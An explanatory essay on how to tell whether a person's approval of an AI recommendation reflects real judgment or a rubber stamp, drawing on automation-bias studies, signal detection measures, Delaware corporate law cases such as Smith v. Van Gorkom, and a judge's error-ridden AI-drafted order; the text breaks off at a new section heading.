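# When human approval of an AI recommendation is an informed decision

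## What a rubber stamp is and how independent judgment can be measured

Human sign-off means that an AI system recommends a decision and a person, the approver, must approve it before it takes effect. For example, radiologists confirm a system's reading of a scan, claims reviewers at insurers confirm a proposed denial, and software developers merge code that a model wrote. Organisations want the approver to answer for the decision and to stop it if it is bad. Anyone who signs becomes answerable, but to stop a bad decision the approver has to examine the recommendation and be willing to refuse it. An outsider who sees only the finished approval usually cannot tell whether that happened.

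Courts have faced this difficulty with boards of directors. Judges cannot observe what directors were thinking, so they examine the decision process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court considered how long the board took, what it read, and whom it consulted. Similar evidence is available for people who approve AI outputs, often in finer detail because software can log every click. The strength of this evidence depends on what it is used to prove.

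A signature can be weak evidence that a judge reviewed an order, as a case from Mississippi shows. On July 20, 2025, Henry T. Wingate, a federal district judge, issued a temporary restraining order that paused a state law against diversity programs in public schools. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he signed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, listed the problems that the defendants had raised: the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law, made statements the record did not support and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the case. In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, to help draft the order, and that his chambers had docketed an early draft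 by mistake. He called it "a lapse in human oversight."

Orders from those chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check. This order skipped them but carried the same signature and legal force as any other, so nobody could have told from the signature that the review was missing. The errors came to light because the opposing lawyers read the order and knew who the parties were.

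### The terms

A rubber stamp is an approval that the approver would have given even if the recommendation had been visibly wrong. Independent judgment is a verdict that depends on the merits of the case, so it would change if the available evidence showed the recommendation to be wrong. A single approval by itself is almost never enough to tell which of the two it was, because both definitions depend on what the approver would have done in a situation that did not arise.

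The word "visibly" matters because approvers can fairly be faulted only for missing errors that the available evidence would expose. Suppose a fraud system flags the wrong customer because a bank mistyped an account number, and nothing in the file reveals the typo. An approver who signs off on that flag has not failed to exercise judgment.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while actual control weakens. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection that judging requires. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play in running AI systems, states that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, does not become an overseer by clicking. Good working conditions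 make judgment possible, but they don't show that it took place, because an approver with ample time and authority can still approve everything without judging.

Much of the research on why people approve recommendations without checking them concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, where the approver acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the approver overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers had found both kinds of error in aviation and in monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation.

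Errors of omission are easy to overlook because they leave no bad advice to identify afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included a high proportion of AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in a clinic. The review also reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to any source that sounds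 informed.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Both are outcomes, and automation bias is only one possible cause. An approver can also accept a wrong recommendation out of ignorance or by mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, which it takes to mean telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. It found 22 studies that measured this objectively, and excluded others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched their answer. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so there is less laboratory evidence of this kind about people who approve recommendations professionally than the amount of research on trust in AI might suggest.

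### Telling judgment apart from what resembles it

An approval is a rubber stamp if nothing in the file could have changed it, even if the reviewer is careful. Suppose a claims reviewer reads every page of every file, spends twenty minutes on each one, can explain how the system reached its recommendation, and is legally responsible for the result. Whenever she disagrees with the recommendation, she approves it anyway because the system has seen far more claims than she has. Her approvals are rubber stamps, although she will be right 95% of the time if the system is.

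If the reviewer would be right only 80% of the time on her own, deferring to the system is the better policy, and claimants would suffer if she kept second-guessing it. That is a sound argument for letting the system decide, but it gives no reason to think her approval is a check on it. Raees and Papangelis likewise describe people who follow a highly accurate system on every decision as complying with it, even though they may do well. The reviewer can exercise independent judgment without trusting herself over the system in close cases. She can defer nearly always, provided that some evidence would be strong enough to stop her.

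An official might reject every twentieth recommendation so that nobody can accuse him of rubber-stamping. The logs would show regular disagreement, but he would be rejecting good and bad recommendations alike, and the contents of the file would influence him no more than they influence the claims reviewer.

A hospital pharmacist can approve every dose an AI system recommends and still exercise judgment each time. She checks each dose against the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs, arrives at the same figure, and signs. In a month she does this two hundred times without an override, because the system made no mistake that she could have found. Her approval record is identical to that of a colleague who approved all two hundred without checking.

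Legal responsibility is also a separate matter, because a person who signs an order can be answerable for it without having read it. Wingate wrote that it was his job to ensure the veracity of the cases cited in his opinions, and that was equally true on July 20.

### How far a wrong suggestion can pull an expert

Sánchez regards *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) as the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

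Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. All of them could see the image and were free to disagree. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images shown with a wrong suggestion.

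The figures are not estimates of how often this happens in a hospital. Sánchez points out that a system that errs in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Progress in AI since 2023 does not affect the result, because the result is about the readers and the suggestions came from the researchers, not a real model. Better systems make wrong suggestions rarer, but they may also give an approver less reason to keep looking for them.

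The problem also occurs outside radiology. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

### Three approvers and a thousand recommendations

Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and three approvers each review all 1,000. A accepts everything. B rejects 49, of which 30 are wrong and 19 are right. C also rejects 49 but picks them at random, so about two or three of them are wrong.

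| Approver | Wrong ones rejected (of 50) | Right ones rejected (of 950) | Override rate | Catch rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| B | 30 | 19 | 4.9% | 60% | 96.1% |
| C | about 2.5 | about 46.5 | 4.9% | about 5% | about 90.6% |

The override rate is the share of all recommendations that an approver rejects or changes. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the approver rejects. B and C have the same override rate, so a manager who looked only at that rate would think the careful approver and the random one were equally good.

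Accuracy is only a slightly better measure. It separates A from B by 11 decisions in a thousand, and a small change can reverse the order. If B had wrongly rejected 40 recommendations instead of 19, B would be right 94.0% of the time, which is worse than A, while still catching 30 of the 50 errors. Whether that makes B the worse approver depends on how much harm each type of error does. If approving a wrong recommendation does ten times the damage of rejecting a right one, A's thousand decisions do 500 units of damage and this B's do 240.

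The catch rate cannot stand alone either, since somebody who rejects everything catches all 50. What follows from the definition of independent judgment is a comparison of two rates:

P(reject | recommendation wrong) − P(reject | recommendation right)

For B this is 60% minus 2%, or 58 percentage points. It is zero for A, C and the person who rejects everything, because their verdicts do not depend on the merits, though they may depend on other things.

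The same two rates determine how much more confident an approval should make anyone who relies on it. Before human review, each recommendation has a 95% chance of being right. The chance is still 95% after A or C approves it. Of the 951 recommendations that B approves, 931 (97.9%) are right, so B's review cuts the share of errors among approved recommendations from 5% to 2.1%.

Psychologists have a standard way of describing such differences, called signal detection theory. It splits performance into sensitivity, written d′, which is the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, written c, which is how much evidence a person wants before raising an alarm. With H for the rate of hits, F for the rate of false alarms, and Z for the function that converts a proportion into a score on the normal curve:

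d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

If a wrong recommendation is the signal to detect and a rejection is the alarm, B has a d′ of about 2.3 and a criterion of about 0.9, while C has a d′ of zero and a criterion of about 1.7. Neither measure can be calculated for A, who never raises an alarm. Only d′ measures judgment in the sense used here. The criterion measures willingness to say no, which an approver also needs, but the official with his one rejection in twenty has that too.

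Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured sensitivity and the criterion c and found an effect of AI advice that does not show up in accuracy figures. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. A control group worked without AI. Three groups saw AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time, one group without additional material and two with it. A fifth group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw recommendations declared a theme present on less evidence than the control group, a difference of 0.19 to 0.34 in c, while those who explored without a recommendation stayed close to the control group.

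Benk and Miller illustrate the worry with two forensic analysts who name the same suspect but may apply different standards of proof, because one agreed with an AI match and the other worked through the evidence unprompted. The experiment supports this, with some reservations. The control group had been very reluctant to see a theme, so a lower threshold moved people towards neutrality. Whether that is a loss depends on which mistake is worse, and in a criminal investigation it plainly could be. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task discriminated better but shifted their thresholds just the same. Those participants were lay people who were good at word puzzles, so the finding may not apply to forensic analysts.

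### What the approver would have decided alone

When an approver accepts a wrong AI recommendation, the AI may not have caused the error. She may have abandoned a correct view of her own, or she might have made the same mistake without the AI. The result is the same for the patient or claimant, but anyone measuring whether the AI displaces human judgment needs to distinguish the two cases.

Researchers deal with this by looking at disagreements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's reliance level as

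γ = Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>]

which is the probability that the final decision *a* matches the AI's recommendation, counting only the cases where the AI and the human recommended different things. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts such cases by who was right. If the person was right at first and the AI wrong, switching is over-reliance and holding firm is correct self-reliance. If the AI was right and the person wrong, switching is correct and holding firm is a mistake. Where the first view already matched the advice, nobody can infer reliance in either direction. This is a stricter notion of over-reliance than the plain one of accepting a wrong recommendation, and it has a practical price: somebody has to record the approver's view before the recommendation appears.

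The alternative is a comparison group that never sees the AI's advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included one. Thirteen family physicians from the Madrid health service held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed its suggestions. In the other 120, the assistant produced suggestions that the physician did not see.

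In the visible condition, the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of them (56.9%). In the hidden condition, the suggestion was wrong in 47 consultations, and physicians who had not seen it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 (40.4%). The visible rate alone therefore overstates how much physicians relied on the AI. On the raw rates, about 21 of the 29 visible matches would have happened anyway, and seeing the AI's suggestion accounts for about eight. Cusacovich and colleagues call the hidden matches "error concordance" and use "adoption" only for the visible ones.

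The overlap was so large because the assistant had only the patient's answers to the physician's questions. If the physician didn't ask about the key symptom, neither the physician nor the assistant had that information.

Even the eight are uncertain, because the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant (P = .09). After adjustment for physician and case, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +36.8, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The assistant helped overall, raising the adjusted share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The paper's affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason to want the result replicated elsewhere, though the data and code are public.

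In the mammography study, Dratsch and colleagues compared readers' ratings after right and wrong suggestions but did not test readers without suggestions. The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, and the experiment cannot show how large each effect was. The drop still shows that the suggestions strongly affected the ratings.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on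 30 readings, so the apparent resistance of the very experienced readers is only a hopeful sign. The results do suggest that almost all the errors caused by false alarms can come from junior readers.

An organisation can collect its own baseline. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose periodic "AI-off" assessments, in which people do the task without help, to check whether their unaided performance is holding up. They tried their measures only in a computer simulation, but the idea is simple enough to use anyway, because an approver who cannot find the errors without the AI is unlikely to find them in the AI's output.

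### When a process marker is evidence of judgment

All these measures require knowing which recommendations were wrong, and an organisation usually does not know this at sign-off. It can find out for a sample by planting errors, which means inserting recommendations known to be wrong among the real ones. For the rest, it can use process markers, which are observable features of how an approval was made, such as the minutes spent or the documents opened.

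A marker is useful only if it is commoner among approvers who judge than among rubber stamps. It is not enough that careful people display it. Careful approvers nearly all log in with a password, and so do careless ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this in a number:

LR = P(marker | judged) ÷ P(marker | rubber stamp)

When an approval has the marker, the odds that it was independently judged equal the odds before checking multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. When the marker is missing, the same calculation uses the probabilities of its absence.

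The percentages in the next table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. In this example, half of all approvals are judged and half are rubber stamps.

| Marker (invented figures) | Among judged approvals | Among rubber stamps | Chance of judgment if present | Chance of judgment if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the case file, the only place where the evidence is | 100% | 80% | 56% | 0% |
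| Wrote down a specific discrepancy that proved real | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Ticked "I have reviewed this" | 99% | 98% | 50% | 33% |

If the approver never opened the file and the evidence was nowhere else, the verdict cannot have depended on that evidence. An opened file is only weak evidence of independent judgment, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, because in this example most rubber-stampers open it too. Markers like this one can therefore identify a rubber stamp but can hardly rule one out. A written discrepancy is strong evidence of independent judgment, with a ratio of 20, but its absence means little, since most recommendations are sound and contain no discrepancy to write down. The pharmacist with her two hundred correct doses would have no such note. A ticked box is almost no evidence, because almost everybody ticks it.

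Several weak markers do not necessarily add up to a strong one. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the markers are statistically independent among approvers who exercise judgment and, separately, among rubber stamps. Time on screen and documents opened fail that condition, because an approver who opens three documents and then leaves the desk scores well on both.

The ratios also assume that approvers are not trying to produce the marker. Suppose an organisation notices that its best reviewers open the file, so it sets the software to block the "approve" button until the file has been open for two minutes. Every approval now shows an opened file and at least two minutes, whether or not the approver judged the case, so the ratio falls to 1. Unopened files, which used to expose the worst cases, disappear from the logs. The rule may still do some good, because a few people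 who would have skipped the file will now glance at it and see something wrong. The organisation could detect that benefit from a rise in the catch rate, but no longer from the marker.

Wingate's reforms are rules of this sort. A second law clerk now has to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The printouts protect against invented precedents even if the staff are inattentive, because nobody can print a case that does not exist. They don't show that anyone read the cases. A clerk could also have attached every cited case to the July order without correcting any of the errors the Senate Judiciary Committee listed in it, which concerned the parties, the wording of a statute, the record and four people with no part in the case.

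## What corporate law requires of an informed decision

Boards of directors spend much of their time approving managers' proposals, and shareholders who think a board approved a bad one can sue. In Delaware, where a large share of American public companies are incorporated, judges begin such cases with the business judgment rule. *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) describes the rule as a presumption that the directors "acted on an informed basis, in good faith" and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless the challenger rebuts that presumption, the court lets the decision stand, even if it turned out badly.

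Directors count as informed if, before deciding, they learned all the material information reasonably available to them. This obligation is part of the duty of care, not the duty of loyalty, which forbids self-dealing. Directors breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, so a board can be noticeably careless without breaching it. Gross negligence has a special meaning in Delaware corporate law. Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, describes it as conduct "akin to recklessness."

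The phrase "reasonably available" serves the same purpose as "visibly" in the definition of a rubber stamp. Being informed requires less than exercising independent judgment, since a fully informed director can vote with the chairman whatever the information shows.

### The sale of Trans Union

Trans Union was a railcar-leasing company with strong cash flow and more tax credits than it could use. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, began considering a sale. His chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had done rough calculations for a leveraged buyout, a purchase financed largely by loans that the company's own cash flow repays. Based on these, a buyout looked very easy at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. Van Gorkom settled on $55 and had the company's controller work out whether a buyer could repay the loans at that price, but nobody worked out what the company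 was worth.

Van Gorkom took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed to offer $55 and demanded an answer by Sunday evening, September 21. On Friday, Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day without telling most of the directors why. An hour before the meeting, he described the offer to his senior managers, and only the two who already knew of it supported it.

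The board met for about two hours. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes and did not mention that he had proposed the $55 himself, or how he had arrived at it. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. Romans told the directors that he thought $55 was fair, though at the low end, and that his studies were not a valuation. By the directors' account, a lawyer advised them that the law did not require an outside opinion on the price and that they might be sued if they refused the offer. They approved the merger. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

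The price was 48% above the shares' last closing price, and holders of 69.9% of the shares later voted for the merger, with 7.25% against. Some shareholders still sued. The trial judge found for the directors, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision three to two in January 1985.

### What the majority counted

Writing for the majority, Horsey gave three reasons. The directors had not found out what part Van Gorkom played in forcing the sale and setting the price. They did not know the company's intrinsic value. In those circumstances, they were grossly negligent in approving the sale after considering it for two hours, with no prior notice and no emergency.

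The two hours appear only in the last reason, together with the other facts, and no single fact about the process decided the case. Horsey wrote that a board need not commission an outside valuation or obtain a fairness opinion (an investment bank's view that a price is fair), and that directors need not read every contract word for word. The majority wanted some credible evidence from the time of the decision that the directors knew what they were doing.

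The hastily called meeting, a sale the board had never discussed, the buyer's deadline and the lack of documents together gave the directors a duty to ask questions. Nobody asked Romans why $55 was at the bottom of his range, what his study was for, or whether his department could assess the price in the 36 hours that remained. Horsey concluded that Romans would presumably have said that the calculations were rough, that they tested whether a buyer could finance the purchase, and that senior managers thought the offer too low. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate code protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, but it did not protect this board, because the directors had relied blindly.

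The majority ruled on how the directors had made their decision and never found that $55 was too low. The plaintiffs had not claimed that the price was grossly inadequate, and Horsey left the value of the shares for the lower court to determine. He also refused to let the directors defend their September decision with what they learned afterwards.

### The case for the directors

Justice John McNeilly accepted the majority's account of the business judgment rule but rejected nearly everything else in its opinion, which he wrote "reads like an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury." He argued that directors with this board's experience and knowledge of the company could make an informed decision on the spot. The five directors who worked for Trans Union had been employed there for a combined 116 years. Four of the five outsiders had run large companies, and one of those four, Graham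 Morgan, had been involved in 31 or 32 takeovers. In July the board had reviewed a new five-year forecast, and in August it had heard the results of an 18-month Boston Consulting Group study of every Trans Union subsidiary.

He also thought that the market had confirmed the price. That autumn Trans Union's investment bank, Salomon Brothers, listed more than 150 possible buyers, but no firm offer above $55 remained. The investment firm KKR bid $60 in December but withdrew within hours. Justice Christie also dissented, writing in a few lines that the record as a whole supported the directors.

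The dissenters have a good case on the length of the meeting. Two hours may be plenty for people who have discussed a company for years, and the length of a meeting doesn't show how much they already knew. The dissenters' case is weaker on the price. Neither study valued the company for a sale, and according to Horsey nobody referred to them at the meeting. However well the directors knew the railcar business, they did not know that their chief executive had taken the price from a financing calculation. The market test was also less open than it sounds. GE Credit, a subsidiary of General Electric, was prepared to offer $2 to $5 a share more but needed another 60 to 90 days, and Pritzker refused to extend the deadline.

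Horsey also had a precedent for discounting experience. In *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), a board had approved a sale of assets worth $480 million in a couple of hours, on a day and a half's notice. The judge blocked the sale even though the board was sophisticated and an energy crisis gave it a real reason to hurry.

### Why a ruling like this is now rare

The decision alarmed directors and their insurers. *Good Monitoring, Bad Monitoring* (Grinstein and Rossi, 2014) cites estimates that premiums for directors' liability insurance rose by more than 900%. In 1986 the Delaware legislature responded with section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter remove directors' personal liability for damages when they breach the duty of care. This protection, called exculpation, does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain. Grinstein and Rossi report that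 94% of Delaware firms then amended their charters. In 2022 the legislature extended the option to officers, but only for suits that shareholders bring directly.

OpenCasebook's *The Duty of Care*, a set of teaching materials, describes *Van Gorkom* as the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for breaching the duty of care. It adds that a court today would be unlikely to do so on the same facts, even without an exculpation clause.

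The case that came closest concerned The Walt Disney Company. Disney hired Michael Ovitz, a powerful Hollywood agent, as its president in 1995, dismissed him after 14 months and paid him severance worth about $130 million. Shareholders sued the directors, partly over how they had approved his contract. Disney's compensation committee had approved the terms at a meeting that resembled Trans Union's in some respects.

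| | Trans Union board, September 20, 1980 | Disney compensation committee, September 26, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of meeting | About two hours | One hour, including other business |
| Notice | Most directors learned the subject at the meeting | All four members had known of the deal since August |
| Papers | Nothing on the sale that anyone had time to study | A term sheet, but no draft of the contract |
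| Valuation | None | One member's spreadsheets, which he testified that he shared |
| Outside expert | Van Gorkom did not invite the investment bank | A pay consultant was available by telephone, but nobody called |
| Ruling | Gross negligence | No breach of the duty of care |

The trial judge, Chancellor Chandler, sharply criticised the directors but cleared them, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2005). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his ruling in 2006. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Business Judgment Safe Harbour*, the court held that the committee's process was not a breach, although it fell far short of best practice, partly because the minutes left out work that members had done between meetings. The court also rejected the argument that deciding without adequate information and deliberation amounts to bad faith (Perkins Coie, 2006).

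OpenCasebook asks students whether the two processes really differed in substance. They differed in one way that matters for judgment. Two of the four Disney committee members had spent part of August working through the value of Ovitz's stock options with the consultant, and they presented their analysis to the other two. Nobody at Trans Union had done a comparable analysis of the company's price.

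Most charters now protect directors from having to pay damages for carelessness, so shareholders who want damages usually have to allege something worse, such as bad faith. In January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had removed its bolts for a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of warnings about manufacturing. Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. Bad faith requires directors to know that they are failing in their duties, and she called it "qualitatively different from, and more culpable than" gross negligence.

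Boeing's board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Some of the reports it received contained bad news, including one showing that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete and that efforts to stop this had not yet led to meaningful improvement. Zurn regarded that as a continuing risk that management was working on, not a warning that required the board to act.

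The suit was about years of oversight, so it did not change what a board must know before it approves a particular deal. But it limits what anyone can infer from a ruling in the directors' favour. Skadden, a law firm, calls the hurdle for shareholders "daunting." Directors can meet their obligation by receiving reports, discussing them and trusting management's account of the remedy, even if nothing in the reports could have changed what they did.

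### Ritual and paper

One criticism is that a board can protect itself from liability without making better decisions. It can hold a longer meeting, pay a bank for a fairness opinion and have its lawyers write fuller minutes. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to "create a contemporaneous record" that they actively engaged with the risks reported to them. This is sensible advice, but a board could follow it fully without changing any of its decisions.

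The majority in *Van Gorkom* did discount one record that, on paper, showed a far better process than in September. Trans Union's board met again on January 26, 1981, after shareholders had sued, with three outside lawyers present. By the end of the meeting, the directors had learned that Van Gorkom had suggested the price and that senior managers thought it too low. According to the minutes, they discussed the whole history of the deal "at great length," and each director individually voted to keep recommending the merger.

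Horsey held that the January vote did not cure the defects in the board's earlier approval. Legally, the directors could only recommend the merger or cancel the agreement, though they believed they could also oppose the merger or stay neutral. Cancelling would have exposed the company to a suit from Pritzker for breach of contract. By the definition used here, the January vote was close to a rubber stamp, however long the discussion, because hardly anything the directors heard could have changed it.

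The usual defence of reviewing directors' process is that judges can find out whether directors read a contract but are badly placed to say whether a merger was wise. *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, a guide to the doctrine, explains that the rule stops courts from second-guessing independent directors who took due care and has courts look at how they decided. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling that it is "almost impossible for a court, in hindsight," to determine whether directors evaluated a risk properly. Grinstein and Rossi also list fears that personal liability would discourage worthwhile risks and keep talented people off boards.

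Not everyone accepts the argument that judges lack the competence to review business decisions. Grinstein and Rossi quote the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel, who asked why judges who can decide whether engineers designed a jet engine's compressors properly cannot decide whether a manager was negligent in keeping a bad subordinate. The argument is still a respectable reason for courts to prefer reviewing process. It implies that judges would do more harm if they graded the decisions themselves, but not that process is a good measure of judgment.

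### Whether boards decided better afterwards

There is little evidence on whether the *Van Gorkom* tests improved decisions after 1985. The most useful study is by Grinstein and Rossi, who compared the share prices of Delaware companies with those of similar companies incorporated elsewhere, which the ruling did not bind. Few people had expected the ruling, so any sudden gap in share prices between the two groups probably reflects what investors thought of it.

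The effect depended on industry growth. Over ten days, Delaware firms in high-growth industries lost 2.10% relative to their matches, while those in low-growth industries gained 1.40%. The gain was smaller and statistically weaker when larger firms were given more weight. Around the enactment of section 102(b)(7), which largely undid the ruling, the pattern reversed, with high-growth firms gaining about 1% and low-growth firms losing about 3.5%. Those movements are harder to attribute to the new law because investors could anticipate it.

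Grinstein and Rossi attribute their results to boards becoming more cautious under the threat of liability. Caution helps shareholders in a mature industry where managers tend to invest too much, but hurts them where good opportunities are plentiful. In the year after the ruling, low-growth Delaware firms did cut capital spending and acquisitions relative to similar firms elsewhere. They also tested whether investors were simply expecting fewer takeovers, and found much the same results among firms whose managers owned so many shares that a takeover was already unlikely.

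These findings don't measure whether directors became better at telling good proposals from bad ones, an ability that signal detection theory calls sensitivity. They look like a shift in the criterion, the amount of evidence a board wants before it approves a proposal. Sensitivity may have improved too, but share prices cannot separate the two, because a board that rejects more proposals of every kind will do well in an industry where most proposals are poor.

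### From the boardroom to AI sign-off

It is tempting to borrow these tests for people who approve AI recommendations. Courts have decades of practice with them, and an organisation could adopt them tomorrow. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. An outsider can observe how an approver reached a decision.
2. Approvers who follow a good process tend to exercise good judgment.
3. What holds for boards in these respects holds for other approvers.

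If all three are true, then the time spent, the materials reviewed and the advisers consulted can distinguish an informed sign-off from a rubber stamp.

On the surface, human approval of an AI recommendation is easier to observe than a boardroom decision. The Trans Union plaintiffs had to question eight of the ten directors under oath, and they never obtained the original merger agreement. The directors later said they had attached conditions to their approval, but the minutes did not mention them. A claims system, by contrast, can log when a reviewer opened each document, to the second.

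But the majority gave the most weight to what the directors knew about the price and which questions they had not asked, and much of that came out in testimony. A click log doesn't capture this kind of information unless someone designs it to. Records can also make a decision look less careful than it was. The Disney committee did much of its useful work in telephone calls and spreadsheets that the minutes omitted.

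As with the unopened case file, poor process is much stronger evidence against good judgment than good process is for it. Trans Union's directors had no information about what the company was worth, so their approval could not have depended on it. Directors who have that information may still not use it, and Delaware judges have not claimed otherwise. The judges developed these tests to set a minimum for liability, and nobody has validated them as predictors of sound judgment. *Van Gorkom* is not even a clear example of a bad process producing a bad decision, because the majority reversed without finding that the price was wrong. Lawsuits would also be a poor sample for testing whether good process predicts good judgment, since shareholders seldom sue over a careless decision that made them money.

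A minimum standard can be perfectly accurate and still reveal little about the people who meet it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of an organisation's 1,000 approvers rubber-stamp recommendations, and that 20 of those 300 are careless enough for a court to find gross negligence. A test that identifies exactly those 20 makes no errors, but 280 of the 980 people who pass still rubber-stamp, so the share has fallen only from 30% to 28.6%. The business judgment rule also starts by presuming that directors were informed. That makes sense for a judge deciding whether a director must personally pay damages, but an insurer that wants to know whether its reviewers catch wrongful denials has no reason to presume that they were informed.

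A board also makes only a few large decisions a year, while someone who approves AI outputs may face hundreds of similar cases a day. At 300 cases in an eight-hour day, each gets 96 seconds. No reviewer could give every case the two hours that were too few for Trans Union's board, and most cases would not warrant that much time.

Directors can also consult people who know more than they do. Romans was in the room, the directors could have adjourned until later that afternoon, and Salomon Brothers had a merger specialist in the same city. Someone approving an AI recommendation often has only the file and the recommendation to work from, with other cases waiting.

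The law does not always judge a board's directors individually. One Trans Union director, Thomas O'Boyle, was ill and missed both the September and October meetings. After the ruling, he argued that his absence should excuse him. The majority replied that he had raised the point too late, because he had joined the other directors in a common defence. His liability is therefore not evidence of how he would have judged the offer.

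A board may sell its company only once, so nobody can calculate how often it catches bad mergers, and a court has little choice but to look at its process. Someone who approves 300 recommendations a day makes too many decisions for boardroom standards to be practical, but that volume also lets the organisation measure how well they decide. It can plant errors among the recommendations or check a sample of the decisions against what later proved true. The main reason for relying on process, that nobody can grade the decisions, is therefore much weaker here.

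The majority's reasoning in *Van Gorkom* does carry over. Horsey asked whether the circumstances called for a question and what the answer would have revealed. He did not require a set number of minutes or pages. An auditor could apply the same test to a sample of human approvals of AI recommendations. Suppose a claims reviewer has approved forty routine denials in a morning. The forty-first denies a treatment that the system has always allowed, and the doctor's notes are missing from the file. Ninety-six seconds may have been enough for each of the first forty, but if she spent the same time on the next one and never asked for the notes, she made much the same mistake as Trans Union's directors.

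## How public law and AI regulation define meaningful human review

Judges also review government officials' decisions by looking at process. Officials sign orders that their staff prepared, from files they may barely have opened, and courts in the United States and Britain established what such a signature requires long before software began making recommendations. Legislators and regulators have since written further tests for decisions that involve algorithms. Several of these tests cover questions that Delaware's judges do not ask about directors, such as whether the approver understood the subject or was free to say no.

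### Officials who sign what others prepared

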